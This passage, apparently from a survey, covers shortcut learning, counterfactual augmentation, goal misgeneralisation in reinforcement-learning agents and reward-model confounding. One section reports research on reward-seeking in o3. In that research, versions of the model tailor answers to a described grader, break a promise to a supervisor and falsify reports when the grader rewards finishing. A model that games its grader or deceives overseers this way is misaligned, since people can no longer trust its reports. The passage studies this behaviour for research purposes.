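Joshi and He then looked for the same effect in text, using the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers had edited the sentences to change the answer. For example, a picture caption mentions two children eating a pizza, so "the two children are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" creates a contradiction. A model trained only on the verb edits could learn to check verbs and ignore numbers.

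They sorted the edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of one type. The baseline was fine-tuned on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives percent accuracy on test sets built from each type of edit.

| Edits in training | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
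| None | 75 | 75 | 77 | 74 | 69 | 66 |
| Word replaced | 80 | 69 | 71 | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| Words inserted | 68 | 79 | 71 | 66 | 55 | 70 |
| Phrase replaced | 77 | 76 | 75 | 71 | 67 | 70 |

Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest type of edit, did little harm. The harm also mostly disappeared when edits made up only a tenth of 7,000 training examples. On a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on word replacements raised accuracy on all five types of test edit, even with only 683 edits among 9,427 examples.

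Joshi and He found that adding types of edit helped more than adding examples. With the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose as they added types of edit. When they added more examples from the same collection, edited data beat unedited data only below about 2,000 examples. Training on the edits left BERT's accuracy on the new dataset at 60% and lowered that of RoBERTa, the stronger pretrained model, from 74% to 70%.

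The edits even strengthened the known association between negation words and contradiction. On examples with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63% to 56%.

The method is attractive because nobody had to name a confounder. The crowdworkers only had to know what would change the answer, but their habits determined which features the model learned.

### Measuring the confounding

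Two studies used programs to edit images. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) and *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) both begin with a measure of how strongly two attributes of an image are confounded, such as a digit Y and its colour C.

The measure compares P(Y | C), the digits that go with a colour in the data, with P(Y | do(C)), the digits that would go with it if somebody set the colour by hand. It averages the logarithm of their ratio, does the same with digit and colour exchanged, and adds the two results. Neither attribute causes the other, so setting the colour leaves the digits as common as they were, and P(Y | do(C)) is just P(Y). The sum is therefore

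2 Σ P(y, c) log [P(y, c) / (P(y)P(c))],

which is twice the mutual information between digit and colour. It is zero only if they are independent.

With ten digits and ten colours, the measure is 0.07 when the association parameter is 0.1, 1.24 at 0.5 and 4.04 at 0.95. A perfect association would give 4.61. The measure rises 56-fold from the first value to the third, while the parameter rises less than tenfold. It therefore grows much faster than correlation, though both papers call the two proportional.

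### Translating one digit into another

The 2022 method, CONIC, adapts CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two collections of pictures without matched pairs. Suppose that most 7s are red and the user wants 7s in other colours. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the red digits that are not 7s, which are exceptions and therefore few, and the red 7s.
2. Train one network to turn the first collection into the second, and another to turn the results back. Having to restore the original discourages needless changes.
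3. Penalise a translation if the digit stays the same or the colour changes, as judged by two networks trained beforehand.
4. Apply the translation to digits that are neither red nor 7s, so that a green 9 becomes a green 7.

The user has to know the confounder and supply its value for every training image, but not for new ones.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on digits whose colour matched the label 95% of the time, and scored each classifier on images without the association. Adding 10,000 generated images raised accuracy from 46% to 66%. In a version where the background colour was also confounded, 15,000 images raised it from 43% to 92%, and in one with textures instead of colours, from 28% to 78%. A classifier trained only on the 5% of images that broke the association reached between 17% and 34%, well below the results with generated images.

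The result on faces is harder to interpret. Accuracy at recognising blond hair rose from 71% to 80%, but the test set contained only blond men, so a classifier that always predicted "blond" would have scored 100%.

### Diffusion models trained on the exceptions

In 2023, Reddy and colleagues replaced the translation with a conditional diffusion model, which produces images with requested attributes. They trained it on the unconfounded part of the training data, so the fair comparison is with classifiers trained directly on that part, either alone or repeated to match the size of the original dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures are not comparable with those from 2022, because ordinary training on coloured digits gave 70% accuracy in this study and 46% in the earlier one.

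| Task | Ordinary training | Unconfounded part only | Unconfounded part repeated | Diffusion images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one colour | 69.8 | 64.9 | 75.4 | 80.3 |
| Digits, two colours | 50.1 | 48.9 | 57.4 | 73.8 |
| Digits, textures | 41.8 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Faces, blond hair | 91.2 | 83.0 | 92.6 | 94.7 |
| Faces, smiling | 80.9 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 87.4 |

The diffusion images beat repetition by more than 16 points on the digits with two colours or with textures. They did no better on smiling than the unconfounded part alone, which held at least 3,000 pictures of each combination of sex and expression and was apparently large enough to train on.

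A conditional GAN, an older kind of image generator, did worse. Its images lowered accuracy on all three sets of digits, from 42% to 18% on the set with textures.

### The circularity problem

If every 7 in the training images is red, there is no way to tell from those images alone that turning a digit into a 7 and turning it red are different changes. A generator that always makes both changes fits the images perfectly, but its counterfactuals repeat the confounding. To produce a green 7, the generator must have separated digit from colour, which the classifier failed to do.

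Generation therefore gets harder as confounding gets stronger. In the 2022 study, a conditional GAN that took digit and colour as separate inputs still failed to separate them at 95% confounding. If the training set contains all 60,000 MNIST images, there are about 30 images at that level for each of the 90 unusual pairs of digit and colour. Training the generator only on the exceptions, as in the 2023 study, avoids teaching it the association but leaves very little training data.

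A generator needs the same exceptions that Chaibub Neto's regression needs, and probably more of them, because it has to learn what the images look like as well as how far each feature shifts. But it does not assume that the colour adds the same amount to every feature, and it can generate thousands of varied examples from a few exceptions.

In both studies, the digits 0 to 4 were always thin in training and 5 to 9 always thick, while the test digits came in both forms. Because the training images contained no exceptions to this pattern, a generator could not learn from them what a thick 3 looks like. This may be partly why the best model reached only 80% on the simplest task.

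Generated images can also add a new shortcut. Suppose only the unusual combinations come from a generator, and its images are slightly blurred. A network could then predict the label that usually goes with the landscape when an image is sharp, and the opposite label when it is blurred. The user can prevent this by generating the usual combinations as well.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, make counterfactual images without a generator. They find the regions of an image whose removal pushes the classifier towards another class, fill them with blurred or averaged colour, and train on the result with the original label. The user doesn't have to name a confounder. With the image model CLIP, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on ImageNet and by 18 points on a version with drawings and other renditions. But the method makes the classifier rely on more of the picture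 without distinguishing the object from its background. If the classifier already recognised cows by the animal itself, covering the cow would teach it to use the grass.

### Letting a judge label the edits

Knowledge from outside the confounded data can break the circle. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a method of this kind, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), against four others. It corrects a classifier that has already learned a shortcut:

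1. Train a diffusion model on the same confounded images.
2. Alter a training image until the classifier changes its answer, using the diffusion model to keep the image realistic.
3. Ask a judge who knows the task whether the true class has changed.
4. If it has not, the classifier reacted to something irrelevant. Add the altered image to the training data with its original label.
5. Refit the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

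Nobody has to name the confounder, because the classifier's response reveals it. The judge separates the label from the confounder, so the diffusion model does not have to.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the data scarce. Most of the training sets had 800 images. In the symmetric versions, 98% of each class had the usual value of the confounder, so a set of 800 had 8 images of each unusual combination of class and confounder. In the asymmetric versions, only one combination was rare. The networks started from random weights.

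The comparison includes P-ClArC, which is closely related to Chaibub Neto's correction. P-ClArC can estimate the confounder's direction by regressing a layer's values on the confounder within one class. It then removes all variation along that direction, instead of subtracting a multiple of C. RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to the same direction. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of label and confounder.

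| Task and confounder | Uncorrected | Last layer refitted | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
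| The same, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD performed best in six of the nine settings tested. On the asymmetric tissue images it did not help, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%.

The judge was a second network that Delzer and Bender trained on a balanced version of the data. They intended it to stand in for a human expert, but it gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Those methods had the confounder's value for each image, which CFKD did not use. Bender also helped devise CFKD, so a test by an independent team would be useful.

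In this study, CFKD refitted only the output layer. Its 94.5% on the squares therefore means that the original network had already learned the intended feature, even though its answers depended almost entirely on the background. Ordinary last-layer retraining could not get the network to use that feature because it had only 32 balanced images, and the network had usually classified such images perfectly already. The experiment does not show how much more the classifier would gain from retraining every layer with augmentation.

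The other four methods require knowing the confounder. Delzer and Bender also tried to infer it by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. In four of the nine settings, the clustering produced no usable confounder labels.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for surface patterns associated with a label. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that pass a statistical test for this association and repeats the test on held-out examples.

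An association in the data does not prove that a classifier uses the pattern, so the next stage tests the classifier on edited texts. GPT-4o removes the pattern while trying to preserve the meaning, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops significantly, the pattern counts as a shortcut. The counterfactual texts serve only as tests here. For the repair, the code sorts the original training examples into groups, which the user can balance.

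Ravuru and Srivastava applied this method to BERT and RoBERTa, older models whose shortcuts were already known to researchers. For the task of classifying how two sentences relate, the search produced ten patterns, including shared words and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model relied on it.

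The most effective repair trains a simple model on the shortcuts alone and combines it with the main model, so that the main model is less likely to learn them. On HANS, a test with misleading word overlap where guessing gives 50%, this raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65% and RoBERTa's from 74% to 79%. Erasing the shortcuts' directions with LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data by about 15 points.

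For toxic comments, refitting the last layer on the discovered groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59% to 72%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70% with groups labelled by hand. Six of the ten patterns contained words for social groups, and together these covered six of the eight groups in the benchmark, all except "male" and "female".

In an audit of 100 accepted edited texts, 94 kept their original label. When several patterns occur together, the editor removes them all, so the drop in probability is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. On toxic comments, BERT appeared to use all ten patterns when the editor removed them jointly, but only nine when it removed each separately.

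UNMASK does not require advance knowledge of the confounder, but it can find only shortcuts that a rule about the text can express, so it misses those based on topic or style. It would also miss an image shortcut such as the landscape behind a cow, unless someone first wrote a program to recognise grass.

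## Experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past the moved coin, as a test of generalisation. A program generates the levels, so the obstacles vary and an agent has to learn skills that work in levels it has never seen. But the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end of the level.

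### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so this rate means little without a comparison. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected the coin in 55.5% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent's small lead came from avoiding hazards.

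As a better control, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible. Their trained agent earned nearly the same reward as before, so it had been collecting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' comparison was slightly more favourable to the agent, which missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have.

A little variation in training largely solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), the agent pursued the coin far more reliably in the test levels. More variation helped further, though they report these rates only in a plot. Shah and colleagues instead let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in a level, including the first four-fifths, where it had never seen one. The variation only had to make going for the coin a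 better strategy than running to the end, which it could do without covering every position.

Other games needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. It still relied on location when the cheese could appear in a small region around the corner during training, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

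Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal using levels in which the coin had been moved away from the right-hand end, but without rewards for those levels. Their agent explored 50 such levels and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. A proprietary algorithm called ACE then produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the original training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person would look at a typical image for each and choose the correct one. After 100,000 more training steps with the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of the test levels. Without the choice, an agent that maximised the average of the two functions reached 65.4%. Armstrong and colleagues do not report a score for an agent trained with real rewards for moved coins, so the gap between that agent and theirs is unknown.

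### Label, features and confounder in CoinRun

Chaibub Neto's correction requires a label, such as "cow" for a photograph of a cow. This agent is never told the correct action, so reward is the nearest substitute. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, an actor chose the next action and a critic predicted future reward, both using the same learned features.

Of the two tasks, the critic's is closer to classification. Let Y be 1 if the character has reached the coin, C be 1 if it has reached the end of the level, and X be the learned features. The coin and the end wall both change the picture, so predicting Y from X is anticausal. The coin and the end wall are associated because of how the designers built the levels, so the causal diagram is the same as for cows and grass.

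In the training levels, however, Y and C are equal in every image, so the regression can estimate only the sum β_Y + β_C, as with digits whose colour always matches the label. More levels of the same kind would not separate the two coefficients. Because reaching the coin also ended the level, the agent never saw the character at the end with the coin still elsewhere.

The method suits the actor less well. The actor's label would have to be the best action in each situation. Because the situation determines that action, the prediction is no longer anticausal.

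The actor and the critic also learned different shortcuts. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images and found that it was much higher at the end of a level, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through. The critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. A user who recorded "at the end wall" as the confounder could at best have corrected the critic.

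Some wrong goals involve no separate confounder. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape both belong to the object the agent was supposed to find, so the rewards do not determine which is the intended feature.

### How an agent changes its own data

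Unlike a classifier's answers, an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Shah and colleagues showed the consequences in a small grid world where an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. They trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which put it in a situation it had rarely met in training, and it kept collecting now-useless shields when it could have been collecting apples.

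Part of this is the kind of change that Chaibub Neto's method is meant to handle. The game draws monsters and shields the same way throughout, so P(X | C, Y) stays the same and only the mix of situations changes. But the coefficients are estimated from situations the old policy visited, and a corrected policy may visit others. The learned features also change during training, so the user would have to keep re-estimating the coefficients. No fixed correction is right for the shields either, because a shield is valuable while monsters are alive and worthless afterwards.

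Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that learned continually, without restarts, in a world where it earned reward by chopping trees. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. Early in training, the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. It got data that distinguished chopping quickly from chopping sustainably only after it had become competent and cleared almost all the trees in most copies of the world. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, they died out permanently.

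### Goals as patterns of action

A classifier's shortcut shows in single predictions, but an agent's wrong goal can be hidden in many of its actions. If a coin lies halfway along a CoinRun level, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the end of the level both move right until they reach the coin, and they differ only after that. Testing whether individual actions depend on the coin's position would therefore mix many uninformative actions with a few decisive ones.

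Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation over whole trajectories. They compare how probable a trajectory would be for an agent pursuing some reward and for a simple device that reacts to its surroundings without a goal. If the first probability is higher but the agent earns little of the intended reward, it is competently pursuing something else. In a 20-by-20 grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability of being an agent both for a policy that kept going to the goal's old location and for one that followed the goal to its new location. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised a single route and wandered when it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

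The CoinRun agent of Shah and colleagues had a memory component that carried information from one time step to the next. Such an agent could keep track of how far it had moved, so removing position from the features of the current image might not be enough to stop it from using position.

Another example from Shah and colleagues shows that knowing the confounder does not solve the problem. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training a partner sometimes demonstrated the correct order. When the partner was replaced with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, even though it received its past rewards as an input and so had the information it needed to notice the mistake. The partner's route is easy to record, but it influences a long series of the agent's movements. The partner had also never been wrong in training,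 so the training data could not distinguish "follow the partner" from "visit the spheres in the right order".

### Which obstacles a designer could remove

Designers who control the environment can remove several of these obstacles by moving the coin, adding unreliable partners or lengthening the episodes. In the monster game, an agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, because it had also trained with no monsters present. Each of these changes also lets an agent learn the intended goal through ordinary training, so the designer may no longer need to subtract anything.

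Other obstacles are matters of principle. If two goals require the same behaviour in every situation the agent can experience, no method can distinguish them from the data. An agent will also always influence its own data. Correcting the features of one image does not specify what the agent should pursue over time, although correcting a model that predicts reward might indirectly influence what it pursues.

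In practice, designers cannot foresee every feature they would need to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a woman's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met them in restaurants. It might keep booking restaurants after she came to prefer video calls. The researchers point out that countless facts stay fixed during training, and designers cannot list them all, let alone vary them.

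None of these teams tested counterfactual features on an agent, so the mapping above is only an argument. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mention remedies that work differently. One describes the task to the agent in words, and another has the agent ask an expert when a situation is unfamiliar, with a penalty for asking.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for the informative levels automatically. Their method uses regret, the best expected reward achievable in a level minus the expected reward the agent's policy achieves there. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in levels where the coin is elsewhere, so a search for high regret finds those levels even if nobody has thought of the coin's position as a confounder.

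The theory divides levels into two kinds. In ordinary levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In separating levels, a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal and still lose more than C of the true reward. Here C is a constant, not a confounder, and total reward runs from 0 to 1. Separating levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β in use.

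Standard training aims to maximise average reward, but in practice it stops within some ε of the maximum. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in separating ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy, even though it can lose more than βC in use. Suppose 0.1% of training levels separate the goals, ε is 1%, C is 0.5, and every level in use is separating. The policy then loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.5 in use.

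Minimax regret instead chooses the policy with the lowest regret on its worst mix of levels. The theory assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in all of them. If a policy's regret on its worst mix is at most ε, its regret in each level is also at most ε, because a mix can consist of one level alone. The policy therefore loses at most ε in use, or 0.01 in the example, however rare the separating levels were in the original mix.

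The guarantee requires that designers can train on separating levels and that the reward is correct there. It also assumes that the search finds the worst levels, but real methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several such methods in three maze games. The last column gives the approximate share of separating levels at which standard training began to produce the intended goal.

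| Game | Ordinary levels | Separating levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The regret-based methods store the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and train it on those. One of them also edits stored levels into new ones. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of these methods produced agents with the intended goal when 1% of levels were separating, and some succeeded with fewer. The strongest combination used editing and calculated the best possible score exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

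Such exact calculations are rarely possible outside simple games, so the more realistic version estimated the best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved in that level. In the keys-and-chests game, this made the editing method worse than standard training. An agent seldom scores well by chance when there are few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could do.

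This approach addresses the missing overlap by making exceptions more common. Raising their share from 1% to 10% would also reduce the sampling variance of Chaibub Neto's β_C about ninefold. When the training mix contained no separating levels, replaying old levels could not help, but editing could still prevent goal misgeneralisation if the edits could turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

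The results also suggest that subtraction might be useful for agents when about 1% of levels are exceptions. Standard training failed at that rate in two of the games, and a simulator can produce enough levels to estimate a coefficient. It is unclear whether the network would have learned anything about the cheese by then, since the XOR theorem shows that a shortcut with very rare exceptions can suppress the intended feature. Training on high-regret levels avoids this question because it changes what every layer learns.

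### Goals left over from earlier training

Varying the environment late in training may not be enough, because agents can keep goals from earlier stages. Brown and Young used mazes containing objects in four shapes and three colours. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 trained on one object each and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second. They gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and recorded which object it reached first across 100 episodes.

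The agents were surprisingly consistent in choosing between objects, given that they had trained to reach one object at a time. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers all 298 agents in the study, including 190 trained with a distracting object in the maze.

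These agents tended to go by shape more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. The two results come from different networks and objects, so neither supports a general rule about which proxy an agent will adopt. Details of the environment also mattered. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any colour.

An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent that trained on a red diamond before a red cross would value red more and crosses less than if it had trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's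 final preferences considerably.

These leftover goals are hard to correct with regression. The second stage had no blue objects, so its data cannot show how blue affects the features. In the first stage, every goal was a blue diamond, so the data cannot separate the effect of color from that of shape. A designer would have to suspect that blue mattered, then collect new data with blue objects of other shapes.

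Brown and Young's results are more encouraging for a linear method. They measured how far different descriptions of an agent's preferences were from its actual choices. Guessing at random gave an error of 0.368, and using a separate score for every object reduced it to 0.092. Adding a score for the object's colour to a score for its shape reduced the error to 0.125, achieving 88% of the same improvement. The agents' choices were therefore close to additive in colour and shape, although this does not show that their learned features were additive.

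Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history. They fitted its parameters only to agents trained in one stage. On agents trained in two stages, its error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that used only the last goal. Such predictions could help designers decide which features to vary, but so far they apply only to one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

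### Language models that seek the grader's approval

In CoinRun, a designer can separate the proxy from the intended goal by moving the coin. Large language models can learn a proxy that is harder to separate. Much of their reinforcement learning uses a grader, an automated process that scores their outputs. If the grader is accurate, doing what the user wants and doing what the grader rewards are the same behaviour in training.

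Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give an example in which a user asked a version of OpenAI's model o3 for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered "4". The researchers call this reward-seeking, meaning that a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

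They wanted to measure how strongly such beliefs affect behaviour, but a model may recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), therefore changes the beliefs through further training:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite style.
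2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies ordinary tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

The other party was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The documents described only each party's preferences, so the copies had no examples of a model's behavior to imitate.

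Suppose that the grader's preference for a style, compared with a preference for the opposite style, adds w_G to the log-odds that the model uses it, and that the other party's preference adds w_D. The difference between the two copies is then w_G − w_D. A positive difference means that the grader has more influence than the other party, but a difference of zero could mean either that neither preference affects the model or that both affect it equally. The method therefore does not fully test counterfactual invariance, which would require w_G itself to be zero.

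Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the three other parties grew during the run, while the differences among those three changed comparatively little. This suggests that the grader's influence had increased.

The measured effect was larger when the task involved honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

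| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The results were similar in a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports. The late version's honesty depended mostly on which behaviour it had learned the grader would reward.

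Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. One was the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests. That training raised the grader's average advantage on one style from 33 to 86 percentage points. The method worked less well on a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users, which still appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly with short programming tasks.

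More varied training may not remove this proxy. A model that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward in every new situation, so the reward does not push it toward a different goal. Minimax regret has the same problem, because a model that always satisfies the grader has no regret when regret is measured by the grader's scores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that distinguish the goals, but here those are the cases in which the grader is wrong. Correcting the scores in those cases would improve the grader, but the goal "do what the grader rewards" would fit the corrected scores too.

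The synthetic documents create the missing overlap by separating the grader's preference from everyone else's. In principle, one could use them to estimate how the grader's preference shifts a model's learned features, then subtract that shift. Højmark and colleagues used the documents only for measurement. Correcting for the shift would also require knowing what the model believed its grader wanted in each new situation, and models often act on such beliefs without stating them.

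## Reward models learned from human preferences

Nobody can write a program that scores every quality people want in a language model's answers. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

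1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A reward model learned from human preferences is a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' scores, so it is a kind of classifier and can learn shortcuts. If people usually chose the longer answer, length may raise the score. The language model, or policy, then trains by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly, so the shortcut becomes part of its goals. Correcting the reward model could therefore change those goals.

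### Accurate on comparisons, wrong as a goal

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots to demonstrate the problem. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward, trained a reward model on them, and then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
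|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so reinforcement learning had succeeded in optimizing them. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front during training. The reward model gave higher reward to a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance kept falling as the spoon passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

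In the reaching task, the arm learned to spin because fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data. Removing joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs drastically improved the policy. Removing inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the reward model had misused a relevant measurement and there was no separate confounder to remove.

Unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself was wrong. High accuracy on comparisons did not reveal the error, because the policy moved into situations the comparisons did not cover.

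### Preferences do not cause answers

People read the answers before choosing between them, so the answers influence the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and answers as a treatment and the choice as its outcome. A reward model therefore mainly predicts in the causal direction, from the features X to the label Y that they influence. Chaibub Neto's correction assumes instead that Y influences X, as when a cow causes the pixels in its photograph.

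Suppose people's ratings of answers, Y, equal completeness, X, plus random noise. Complete answers tend to be longer, and the correlation between completeness and length, C, is 0.6. Both have a variance of 1. Length does not itself affect the ratings, so there is no length bias to correct. But if the noise also has a variance of 1, regressing X on Y and C gives length a coefficient of 0.37, because a noisy rating leaves completeness uncertain and length helps to predict it. Subtracting 0.37C would penalise the longer of two equally complete answers. If the raters were more consistent and the noise had a variance of 0.1, the coefficient would be 0.08, even though the answers and people's tastes were the same.

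The stability guarantee also no longer applies, because it requires P(X | C, Y) to stay fixed. Reinforcement learning changes which answers the policy produces, and this changes P(X | C, Y). In preference data, P(Y | X, C), which describes how people judge a given answer, is more likely to stay fixed.

In an appendix on causal prediction, Chaibub Neto shows that removing the confounder's effect from a feature does not recover the feature's effect on the label. He adjusts the label instead:

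Y* = Y − γ_C C

Here γ_C comes from regressing the label on the features and the confounder. Computing Y* for new examples requires their labels, which are normally unknown. A reward model could avoid this by fitting each score as q(answer) + γ × length and dropping the length term when scoring new answers. However, a network that reads the whole answer can also encode its length, so the length bias could end up in q unless training prevents it.

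The theory of invariance also needs stronger assumptions here. In anticausal prediction, Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor on the training data remains the best one after an association shift, provided the label frequencies do not change. In the causal direction, they require a "purely spurious" association. For preferences, this would mean that, once length is known, the parts of an answer that length does not affect contain everything relevant to the preference. If a common cause links length and preference, its effect on the preference must also be additive with the effect of those parts.

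Length may well violate the first requirement. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A reward model that ignored everything affected by length might have to ignore useful detail.

An advantage of the causal direction is that a reward model that learned P(Y | X, C) perfectly would need no correction when the mix of answers changed, provided people's judgements are sound and depend only on the answer. But P(Y | X, C) is hard to learn from answers whose good qualities occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers, by constructing preferences that weighted truthfulness at a quarter and instruction-following at three-quarters. They evaluated the reward models on data where the two qualities were negatively correlated. Accuracy was 64.5%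 when the qualities had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation had been 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

Factors outside the answers can also confound preferences. People who want help write different prompts from people who are testing whether a model is harmless, and they judge the answers differently. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recorded each person's objective, which is rarely done in practice, and gave it to the reward models. When the objective completely determined the type of prompt, all three designs scored below 55% on the unseen combinations of objective and prompt. An adversarial penalty improved accuracy when the training data contained some of these combinations.

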